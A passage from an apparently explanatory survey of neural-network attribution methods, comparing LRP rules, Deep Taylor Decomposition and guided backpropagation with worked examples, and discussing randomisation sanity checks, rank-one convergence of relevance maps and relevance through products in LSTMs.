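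The rule also conserves relevance only if a unit has contributions of both signs. A unit with only positive contributions passes down α·Rj, which is twice its relevance when α = 2. If a program treated ReLU(x1) as a linear step with weight 1 followed by a ReLU, x1's score in network A would double to 4.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image network, but α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. *When Explanations Lie* found that much larger values of α and β gave noisy maps. Both results may occur because the scores can grow in size by a factor of α + β at every layer.

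### The z+ rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which divides relevance among the positive contributions only. A unit's positive shares add up to its relevance, so there is no inflation. In network A, x1 receives all the relevance, and the scores are (1, 0).

Removing x2 would raise the output from 1 to 2, and increasing x2 from 1 to 2 would reduce the output to 0. A user would wrongly conclude from these attribution scores that x2 had no effect on the output.

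In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived the rule from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope at a chosen point. They wanted heat maps to be conservative (the scores sum to the output) and positive (no score is below zero). They acknowledge that positivity assumes the model has no contradictory evidence. Network A breaks this assumption because x2 counts against the output.

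Their method compares a unit's inputs with a root point, a nearby set of inputs at which the unit's relevance would be zero. Each input's score is the slope multiplied by its distance from the root point. Take an active ReLU whose relevance equals its activation:

Rj = Σi xi·wij + bj

Suppose that the inputs are never negative, as is true after another ReLU, and that the bias is zero or negative. One can then always reach a root by shrinking the inputs with positive weights and leaving the others alone. Shrinking them by a fraction t lowers the sum by t · Σi xi·w⁺ij, where w⁺ij is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum therefore reaches zero at

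t = Rj / Σi xi·w⁺ij

Each input with a positive weight has moved by t·xi. Multiplying this distance by the weight gives the z+ rule:

R(i←j) = (xi·w⁺ij / Σi xi·w⁺ij) × Rj

Inputs with negative weights have not moved, so they score zero.

In network A, the inner ReLUs output (3, 1), and lowering the first value to 2 brings the final output to zero. The root is therefore (2, 1), and the scores are (1, 0). In this derivation, x2's score of zero means that the comparison held x2 at its actual value. The scores show what raised the output above zero given that value, but they cannot show how x2 itself affected the output.

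A different root gives different scores. The nearest root to (3, 1) in a straight line is (2.5, 1.5), which gives (0.5, 0.5). Here x2 gets credit for being 1 rather than 1.5. Montavon and colleagues call this version the w²-rule, because it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. For pixels they derived another version, the zᴮ-rule, which replaces each contribution xi·wij with

xi·wij − li·w⁺ij − hi·w⁻ij

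where li and hi are the lowest and highest values that the pixel can take, and w⁻ij is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. This compares every pixel with its least favourable value, so no term can be negative.

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on a network with one hidden layer that detected a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They kept every bias at or below zero during training, as their proofs require. The w²- and zᴮ-rules both gave non-negative scores that summed to the output. Judged by eye, the zᴮ maps followed the digits more closely.

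Most trained networks do not meet that condition. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2 + 5) outputs 7 at (3, 1) and would still output 4 if x1 were 0, but a program that applies the z+ rule without the bias assigns all 7 to x1. In deeper networks, the function that links a unit's relevance to the layer below is also unknown. Montavon and colleagues replace it with a model that has the same form as their one-layer network, so the derivation is only approximate there.

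Dropping negative contributions can also hide inputs that raise the output. The minimum network from the discussion of RevealCancel, i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2), outputs 1 at (3, 1). This value equals i2, whose path to the output contains two minus signs. The z+ rule drops the ReLU's negative contribution to the last step, so i2 gets no attribution and the scores are (1, 0). The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 keeps this contribution and gives (0, 1).

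### The γ-rule

The γ-rule favours positive contributions without removing the negative ones. It comes from a 2019 overview chapter by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The rule enlarges every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ, then applies the basic rule:

R(i←j) = xi·(wij + γ·w⁺ij) / [bj + γ·b⁺j + Σi xi·(wij + γ·w⁺ij)] × Rj

In network A, x1's contribution becomes 3(1 + γ), while x2's contribution and the bias each stay at −1. The denominator is therefore 1 + 3γ.

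| γ | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −0.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.06 | −0.03 | 1.03 |
| Towards infinity | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The γ rule is the same as the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. For any finite γ above 0, a user can still see that x2 lowered the output, but will underestimate how much. At γ = 1, x1 appears six times as important as x2, although its contribution to the output unit is only three times as large.

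The formula assumes that inputs are not negative, because a positive weight on a negative input gives a negative contribution. This is one reason to use a different rule for the first layer of an image network, whose input pixels often include negative values after rescaling.

### Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation

Two other methods discard negative signals on the backward pass instead of negative contributions from the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus introduced the first, the deconvolutional network, to visualise what image networks detect. It passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the signal is positive. The second, guided backpropagation, also requires that the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. In the table, g is the signal that reaches a ReLU from the layer above, and z is the ReLU's input on the forward pass.

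| Method | Passes g down if | Network A at (3, 1) | ReLU(x − 10) at x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | g > 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and g > 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |

In network A, a signal of 1 passes through the output ReLU, and the linear step turns it into 1 for ReLU(x1) and −1 for ReLU(x2). Both modified methods block the −1, so x2 again appears irrelevant. The methods differ in the last column, where the deconvolutional rule gives x a positive signal even though the ReLU is off and a small change in x would have no effect.

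These results look like the z+ scores, but they are modified slopes, not shares of the output. If x1 rises to 5, the output rises to 3 and the z+ scores become (3, 0), while guided backpropagation still gives (1, 0). Multiplying the guided backpropagation result by the input gives (3, 0) at the original point (3, 1), where the output is only 1. Montavon and colleagues remark that the deconvolutional method aims to form a pattern that people can interpret, not to give its pixel values any further defined meaning.

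Guided backpropagation does not always highlight the features that would raise the prediction most if they increased, although Anders and colleagues describe it that way. In the saturating network 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2) at (0.2, 0.2), raising either input raises the output by the same amount. But the backward signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so guided backpropagation gives both inputs zero.

### What a conserved total leaves open

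The rules differ in whether their scores on network A sum to the output of 1.

| Rule | Scores | Sum | What happens to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LRP | (3, −1) | 2 | Receives −1 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 | Receives −0.5 |
| The same, bias left out | (2, −1) | 1 | Ignored |
| γ = 1 | (1.5, −0.25) | 1.25 | Receives −0.25 |
| z+ | (1, 0) | 1 | Negative, so ignored |
| Guided backpropagation × input | (3, 0) | 3 | Ignored |

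All the LRP rules in the table conserve the total if one counts the bias's share. Guided backpropagation has no such property.

Individual scores may not be sensible even if they add up to the correct total and none is negative. Montavon and colleagues point out that giving the whole output to the first pixel is both conservative and positive. On network A, this gives (1, 0), the same scores as the z+ rule.

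Deng and colleagues set out three principles for attribution. An effect due to a single input must go entirely to that input, an effect due to several inputs together must go only to those inputs, and no part of that joint effect may be left out. In the function ReLU(x1 − x2) at (3, 1), the ReLU is on and the output is 2, made up of 3 from x1 and −1 from x2. The z+ rule attributes 2 to x1 and 0 to x2. These attributions have the right sum, but the rule breaks the first principle by assigning x2's negative effect to x1.

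### Different rules at different depths

Early users of LRP applied one rule throughout a network. Later ones combined several, and Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, gave the combination the name LRP-CMP, for "composite". Its usual form has three parts:

- The dense layers near the output use the basic rule or the ε-rule, which keep negative contributions and so help to distinguish one class from another.
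- The convolutional layers use the αβ-rule, which limits noise where there are many layers to pass through.
- The first layer, or the first few, use the zᴮ-rule or the flat rule, which spreads each unit's relevance equally over its inputs.

Some versions of LRP use different rules in different layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which uses heat maps to debug image models, applies the ε-rule near the output, the γ-rule in intermediate layers and the zᴮ-rule near the input. In medical imaging, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combines the ε-rule in the dense layer with the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. Assigning rules to layers makes LRP more complicated to implement, according to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023).

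Before Kohlbrenner and colleagues' study, researchers justified composites by how the maps looked. The study measured localisation, the share of all positive relevance that falls inside a box drawn around the object. It tested a CaffeNet model on about 10,000 Pascal VOC images, which often show several kinds of object, and the deeper VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet images. The composites below use the flat rule in the first layer, and "small" objects have boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image.

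| Method | Pascal VOC, all | Pascal VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every pixel | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |
| Basic rule throughout | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| z+ rule throughout | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.470 | 0.212 | 0.710 | 0.312 |
| Composite with α = 1 | 0.535 | 0.301 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| Composite with α = 2 | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |

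The composites were clearly better on Pascal VOC and on small objects. The advantage almost disappeared over all ImageNet objects, and the composite with α = 1 did slightly worse than the z+ rule or guided backpropagation. Large objects fill so much of the image that most methods do well on them.

The z+ rule did worse than the basic rule on Pascal VOC but better on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain the Pascal VOC result by the αβ family's tendency to highlight every object in an image, whichever class the user asks about, which is a bigger problem when an image contains several objects. They explain the ImageNet result by gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in deep networks to resemble noise, which affects the basic rule more in VGG-16.

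Localisation is a fair test only if the model relies on the object rather than its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour, and covering the object lowered the class score more. But the localisation measure ignores negative relevance, so it cannot be used to check whether a rule handles evidence against a class correctly.

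*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* tested different values of γ in a composite of the ε-, γ- and zᴮ-rules. The test placed images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the image of the class being explained. Higher values of γ localised well at every layer tested, as did the z+-rule, which is the limit as γ grows. This supports giving negative contributions little weight, but the measure counts only positive attribution.

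### Recent work on choosing and unifying the rules

Choosing a rule and its parameters by hand for every layer is laborious. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best. They tuned α and β, or ε, separately for each layer of VGG-16 on 64 images. They report that the tuned αβ-rule was far more faithful to the model than the basic rule, with a "faithfulness correlation" of 1.46 against 0.09. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the 1.46 must measure something else, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

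Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, showed that the z+ rule and guided backpropagation share a form, which they call a negative filtering rule. Such rules delete terms from the gradient calculation so that the backward signal lines up better with the layer's activations. The sum of each activation times its signal measures this alignment. In network A, with activations (3, 1), the sum is 2 for the gradient (1, −1) and 3 for the filtered signal (1, 0).

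Maps made by dropping or down-weighting negative contributions may also look clear because the rule approximately reproduces the input image. Zheng and colleagues prove that this happens in a network with one very wide hidden layer of random weights. A recognisable picture is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects what the model has learned.

Deng and colleagues include the αβ-rule among the fourteen methods they unify, but Ancona and colleagues' modified chain rule leaves it out, and Deep Taylor Decomposition justifies only the case β = 0. *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) covers both the gradient and the whole αβ family by describing the backward pass as a game between two players who move from the output towards the inputs. The turn passes to the other player only at a negative weight. An input's score is the total weight of the routes that reach it on one player's turn minus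 the total for the other's.

The best strategies for both players reproduce the gradient under one set of rules for the game and the whole αβ family under another. In network A with α = 2 and β = 1, the positive route has weight 2 and always leads to x1. The negative route has weight 1 and leads to x2 half the time and to the bias otherwise, so the attributions are 2 for x1 and −0.5 for x2.

The game also yields new rules if we change its temperature, a parameter that controls how strongly the players prefer large contributions. At a temperature of 1, contributions of 3 and 1 receive shares of 0.75 and 0.25, as in ordinary LRP. At 0.5, the shares are proportional to the squares of the contributions, so they become 0.9 and 0.1.

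Lower temperatures helped localisation on ViT-B/16, an image model built on attention. A version with a temperature of 0.4 and several other adjustments placed 0.711 of its attribution on the object, compared with 0.644 for the best existing methods and 0.509 for the unmodified αβ-rule. But existing LRP rules were better at identifying the pixels that the model used. In a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels first, where a lower average output is better, AttnLRP, a version of LRP for attention models, scored 6.43. The version tuned for localisation scored 7.48, and a version tuned for this kind of test scored 6.78.

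## Do rules that drop negative contributions still explain the model?

The last layers of an image network turn features such as edges and textures into a score for each class, so a map that explains one of those scores should change when those layers change. A rule that drops negative contributions can hide such a change. Suppose the weight on ReLU(x2) in network A, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), goes from −1 to −0.5. At (3, 1), the output rises from 1 to 1.5, and the z+ scores go from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0). Software usually scales a map to a fixed range before drawing it, so the two maps would look the same, even though x2 now lowers the output by half as much.

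### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In another version, they randomised only one layer at a time. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

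Randomising a network's layers changed the gradient map, but guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals at ReLUs, gave almost the same map however many layers were randomised. For networks that had memorised over 95% of a set of shuffled training labels, the guided backpropagation maps looked somewhat different from those for networks trained on the true labels, but still gave positive scores to most of each digit. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures much like the guided backpropagation maps.

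For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the scores' signs. The rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the maps and their absolute values still looked similar. Both methods multiply by the input, so its outline appears in the map regardless of the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this effect and found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

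A software error exaggerated the result for guided backpropagation. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that a bug in the 2018 code kept the method's maps identical even after randomisation had reached the early layers. With working code, the map for VGG-16 still did not change when they randomised the last layer, so the failure is real but concerns the later layers.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

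*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) offers a reason for the failure. It studies a network with one convolutional layer and one dense layer, both with random Gaussian weights, and proves that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained.

For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and eight filters of length 1 point in directions 45° apart. The patch activates the filters at 0°, 45° and −45°. Suppose their weights in the dense layer are 1, −1 and 1.

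- The gradient adds up the three filters with these weights, which gives (1, −1.41). Its cosine similarity to the patch is 0.58, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.
- Guided backpropagation drops the filter with the negative weight, which gives (1.71, −0.71) and a cosine similarity of 0.92.

With many filters, the components perpendicular to the patch cancel, leaving the patch's direction. The class determines only which filters the rule drops, and any large random selection of filters has about the same average. In the gradient, the positive and negative weights also cancel along the patch's direction, so only noise remains.

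The theory also explains why convolutional networks give clear pictures. A filter that covers a small patch has few weights, so a moderate number of filters is enough to recover the patch. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit covers the whole image. Nie and colleagues found that 70,000 such units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

In a trained VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map keeps the object's edges and loses much of the background. To find out which layers are responsible, Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights up to a given layer and left the rest random. The background disappeared as they added trained convolutional layers, but adding trained dense layers made almost no further difference. They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the gradient maps differed far more between classes than the guided backpropagation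 maps did.

Experiments by Nie and colleagues show that the guided backpropagation map contains little information about which class the dense layers output. But their conclusion that the method is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions is too strong for trained networks, because the convolutional layers help produce the decision and determine which parts of the image remain in the map.

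### Products of non-negative matrices

The z+ rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only, fails for a different reason. Sixt and colleagues write each backward step as a matrix. Every column holds the shares that one upper unit passes to the units below, so its entries are zero or positive and sum to 1. The map is the product

Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ × v

where Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input, and v contains the score of the chosen class and zeros for all other classes.

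Take a network with two units per layer. In every layer, the first upper unit passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first lower unit and 0.3 to the second, while the second upper unit passes on 0.4 and 0.6:

Z = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

The table shows where one unit of relevance ends up, depending on which upper unit it starts from.

| Number of layers | Starting from unit 1 | Starting from unit 2 | Cosine similarity |
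|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.98 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.9999 |
| 8 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) | 1.0000 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 0.3 of its previous size. After eight layers, any starting relevance (a, b) gives a map very close to (a + b) × (0.571, 0.429). Choosing another class or changing the layers above can alter a and b, but this changes only the overall size of the scores, which the software removes when it rescales the map. The product Z⁸ is very nearly a rank-one matrix, meaning one whose columns are all multiples of a single vector.

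The matrices of a real network differ from layer to layer. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices still converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. Two non-negative columns are perpendicular if their upper units pass relevance to entirely different lower units.

The proof uses the angles between columns. Every column of the product is a mixture of the first matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone they form. Multiplication therefore cannot increase the largest angle between columns. Sixt and colleagues show that, outside the exceptional cases, this angle converges to zero as more matrices are multiplied.

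The theorem does not show whether 16 or 50 layers are enough for convergence, so they simulated chains of random matrices with the sizes of VGG-16's layers. Non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the columns were the same up to rounding error. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because units far apart in the image share no inputs. Convergence is local at first and spreads as the filters overlap. The last convolutional layers in ResNet-50 work on a 7 × 7 grid, so a few 3 × 3 filters can spread relevance across most of it.

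### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues then measured convergence directly, without changing the network's weights. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, passed it down using the rule under test, and repeated this with different random numbers. At each lower layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the results, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. A value near 1 means that the relevance from above no longer affects the pattern at that layer.

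They used five random vectors for each of 200 images on three trained networks: a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

| Rule | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Basic LRP rule (gradient × input) | None |
| DeepLIFT | None |
| DeepLIFT with separated streams | At least 0.99, among the fastest |
| z+ rule | At least 0.99, among the fastest |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | At least 0.99 |
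| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolutional network | At least 0.99 |

Depth was not the main cause, because the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because that method is not a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' theory for that case.

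The most direct evidence comes from comparing maps for two classes. Sixt and colleagues applied the z+ rule to one image on VGG-16, first for the class "Persian cat" and then for "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the sum of the absolute differences between them (the L1 norm) was 0.000371. The maps were nearly identical, so they can't explain why the network preferred one animal to the other.

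The αβ-rule converges even though it keeps negative contributions. Negative shares can move two maps further apart. For example, with α = 2 and β = 1, a unit with one positive and one negative contribution passes down 2 and −1. If one upper unit passes down (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2) to a layer with the matrix Z, the maps become (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9), which are further apart than (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). But in the simulations, chains of random matrices converged when the negative entries had a small enough weight.

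Composites, which use the basic rule in the dense layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones, only partly solve the problem. On VGG-16, randomising the dense layers mostly changed the relative brightness of regions in the maps, while the fine detail stayed the same. That may be enough for the localisation tests in which composites did well. On ResNet-50, which has a single dense layer, the composite still converged.

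Other repairs compare classes explicitly. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. If the two maps are nearly identical, this leaves a very small difference, which rescaling then magnifies. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the class scores to make labels compete. With this change, gradient × input and LRP maps pass Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

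### Why DeepLIFT passed

DeepLIFT did not converge because its Linear rule mixes the positive and negative streams. The negative weights let the streams subtract from each other, so the theorem does not apply.

To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues separated the streams, using only positive weights for the positive one and only negative weights for the negative one. The positive stream is then a product of non-negative matrices. So is the negative stream when its layers are paired, because the product of two matrices without positive entries has no negative entries. Both streams should therefore converge. The altered DeepLIFT did converge, although numerical errors spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50.

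This is the strongest evidence for the theory, because changing only the rule, with the same networks and images, produced the failure. It does not show that DeepLIFT's scores are accurate, because a method can respond to the last layers and still give an input the wrong score, as gradient × input does in network A.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped introduce LRP, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first show that its results conflict with those of another kind of test. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules found influential regions much better than the gradient,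 gradient × input or integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse than all three when the weights are randomised.

Part of their explanation concerns how researchers compare maps. The usual measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), depends on the covariance between corresponding patches. Unrelated patches have zero covariance, so a method that produced pure noise would get nearly the best possible score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error. A large change after randomisation may therefore mean only that a method is noisy, as gradients in deep networks often are.

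They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation, for three reasons:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the pixel cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. It should keep a score near zero.
- Skip connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so the explanation should not have changed much either.
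- Large activations tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose a unit has equally many large and small inputs, with each large input at least ten times every small one. If the large inputs' total contribution is positive, their theorem gives a chance of at most about 3% that the small inputs contribute more.

These arguments are convincing against using the test to rank methods. If two methods' maps both change under randomisation, the method whose map changes more is not necessarily better. Binder and colleagues accept that the test can still show whether randomisation affects a map at all. Sarpong and Commey's survey takes a compatible position, calling the test necessary but not sufficient.

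But the arguments do not explain the cat and dog maps, which came from a single trained network with no randomised layers. Measuring cosine similarity convergence also leaves the weights unchanged. A noisy method could score well on this measure, but noise cannot explain why two unrelated relevance vectors end up as the same pattern.

Finding influential regions also doesn't show that a map is specific to a class. Sixt and colleagues point out that ImageNet pictures typically contain one kind of object. A map that marks this object regardless of the chosen class will pick out pixels that matter to the prediction, and covering them will lower the score. Both sets of results can therefore be right. The maps locate content the network responds to, but they may not show which class that content supports. A user can check this for a particular model by computing maps for two classes on an image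 that contains both.

### Information or scores?

Zheng and colleagues accept that the maps hardly change under randomisation, but argue that people misread them. They argue that the maps show the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each pixel. The final map hardly changes because the backward signal still lines up with each layer's activations when the upper layers have random weights.

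They tested this account against the earlier theories on VGG-16. Nie and colleagues' proof assumes Gaussian weights, whereas Zheng and colleagues' proof assumes only that the weights favour no direction. Weights drawn from a ring, which favour no direction but are not Gaussian, produced maps as close to the input as Gaussian weights did. Weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 produced maps that were less close. These results support the more general condition.

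To challenge the rank-one theory, Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them. In a dense layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. They say the theory predicts no change in the maps, but the maps lost much of their content. The experiment shows that some changes in the upper layers do affect the maps. It is weaker evidence against the theory, because deleting nearly all the weights tends to create the zero and perpendicular columns that the theorem excludes. The theorem also allows for regional changes in convolutional networks. Zheng and colleagues' better argument is that guided backpropagation behaves in much the same way without multiplying non-negative matrices, so the rank-one theory cannot be the whole explanation.

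Binder and colleagues tested their third reason by starting the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of its positive activations. The maps differed when they started from a low layer but were nearly the same when they started from a high one, so large activations are not needed to produce the usual map. But the rank-one theory also predicts this result for the z+ rule, because any starting relevance in a high layer should end in the same pattern.

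Zheng and colleagues also fed guided backpropagation maps back into a network as if they were images. They used a ResNet-18 with 92.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and measured how closely its response to the map matched its response to the original image. The results fell into two groups. In one, the map reproduced the original response, and the network's original answers were more often correct. The correlation was weaker when they used the maps only to choose which pixels to keep.

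They repeated this with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give an answer chosen by an attacker. The map alone reproduced the response for two types of attack, BadNet and Dynamic, but not for the other two, InputAware and WaNet, which suggests that those triggers depend on the rest of the image.

These experiments show that the maps retain information the network can use, but they show less clearly whether the backward rule selected that information because of the decision. The network might also recognise an object from its edges alone, so running the same test on the output of an edge detector would be a useful control. If the map is nearly the same for "cat" and "dog", the "information used in the decision" cannot mean the information that favoured one over the other.

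On this account, the maps are no longer attributions in the usual sense. Zheng and colleagues regard pixels with negative values as part of the same useful information, so in their view those values are not evidence against the class.

More recent results show the same pattern of strengths. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compared methods on VGG-16 with a version of ImageNet. Higher values are better for both measures in the table.

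| Method | Localisation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 1.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.551 | 1.945 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.554 | 1.851 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 0.615 | 1.918 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.632 | 2.302 |

Pixel flipping tests whether changing the highest-scoring pixels affects the prediction. Guided backpropagation did best of these methods on both tests, but it had an advantage. Zimmermann and Loho chose its layer to suit the tests, while they computed DeepLIFT and integrated gradients only at the input.

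Their own methods first rewrite the network as the difference between two networks with only non-negative weights, using the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. One of these methods reached a localisation score of 0.651. The rank-one theorem predicts that chains of non-negative weights lose information about the class, and neither localisation nor pixel flipping would reveal that loss in images that each show only one object.

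## How can contributions pass through products, softmax and normalisation?

The rules so far cover weighted sums and functions of a single input. In a weighted sum, each input's contribution is its own term, and in a function of one input, the input must receive the whole change in output. Neither argument applies when a network multiplies or divides two quantities that both depend on its inputs, because the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. LSTMs multiply signals by gates, and transformers contain products and divisions in every layer. Ancona and colleagues state their modified chain rule only for networks without multiplicative units.

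### How the gradient counts a product twice

In their earlier example, ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), now evaluated at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, the two factors rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, so the output rises from 0 to 3. The Rescale multipliers are 1/2 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second. With the ordinary gradient at the product, the scores are 2 × 1/2 × 3 = 3 for x1 and 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 for x2. They sum to 6, again twice the correct total.

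The error has the same form for any product. If the factors go from a0 and b0 to a and b, the change in their product is

ab − a0·b0 = Δa·b0 + Δb·a0 + Δa·Δb

The first two terms are the effects of changing each factor alone, and the last is the extra effect of changing both together. The gradient gives the first factor Δa·b, which equals Δa·b0 + Δa·Δb, and gives the second Δb·a0 + Δa·Δb, so it counts the joint effect twice. In the example, both factors start at zero, so the joint effect is the whole output.

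LRP also stops being equivalent to gradient × input when a network contains products, as *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) points out. Gradient × input counts the relevance of a two-factor product twice. An LRP rule can instead divide that relevance between the factors, but the rule's designer has to choose how to divide it.

| Treatment of the product | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
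| Ordinary gradient | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Equal split | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| First factor as a fixed weight | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| In proportion to the factors, 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients of the whole function | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

Every method except the first is complete, so completeness cannot be used to choose among the rest. Integrated gradients attributes more to x1 because the first ReLU turns on only halfway along the path, when the second factor has already reached 1.5. The Shapley values are 1.5 each because neither input has any effect while the other is zero.

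### Treating a gate as a weight

In an LSTM, one of the two factors in a product is a gate, a sigmoid output that controls how much of the other factor, the signal, passes through. Arras, Montavon and colleagues proposed giving the signal all of the product's relevance and the gate none in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017). They argued that the product's relevance already reflects the gate's effect, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product receives little relevance from the layer above.

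This rule ignores how the inputs set the gate. In the example, x1 gets a score of zero if the first factor is the gate, even though lowering x1 from 2 to 1 would turn the output off. This omission matters less in an LSTM, because each word feeds both the signals and the gates. In the 2017 experiments, words such as "not" still received scores, whose sign depended on whether a positive or negative word followed.

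*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) later justified the rule with Deep Taylor Decomposition. A sigmoid gate is never zero, so the product of gate and signal is zero only when the signal is zero. The nearest root point, where the product is zero, therefore differs only in the signal, so the signal gets all the credit. The argument is exact if the signal passes through a ReLU or no nonlinearity, and approximate if it passes through the usual tanh.

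This reasoning does not extend to products in general. In Ancona and colleagues' example, either factor can be zero, and the shortest way to make the product zero is to lower x1 from 2 to 1. The same reasoning would then attribute the whole output to x1, giving scores of (3, 0).

In the 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues also tested four ways of dividing relevance between the two factors of a product, using an LSTM that classified the sentiment of film reviews. They removed up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, in order of the words' scores, and measured the change in accuracy. Treating the gate as a weight did about as well as the best other methods at finding the most influential words. Splitting relevance equally, in proportion to the two factors' inputs, or in proportion to the absolute values of those inputs did barely better than removing words at random.

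The equal split's poor result is surprising, since the method gives the exact Shapley values in the example above. A likely reason is that an LSTM multiplies its memory by a "forget gate" at every word. An equal split sends half of the memory's relevance to that gate each time, so after ten words only 1/1024 of it remains on the direct path to earlier words. The rest reaches the words through the gates, mostly at later positions. If the gate is treated as a weight instead, relevance shrinks only as much as the memory does. If every forget gate is 0.9, 35% remains after ten words.

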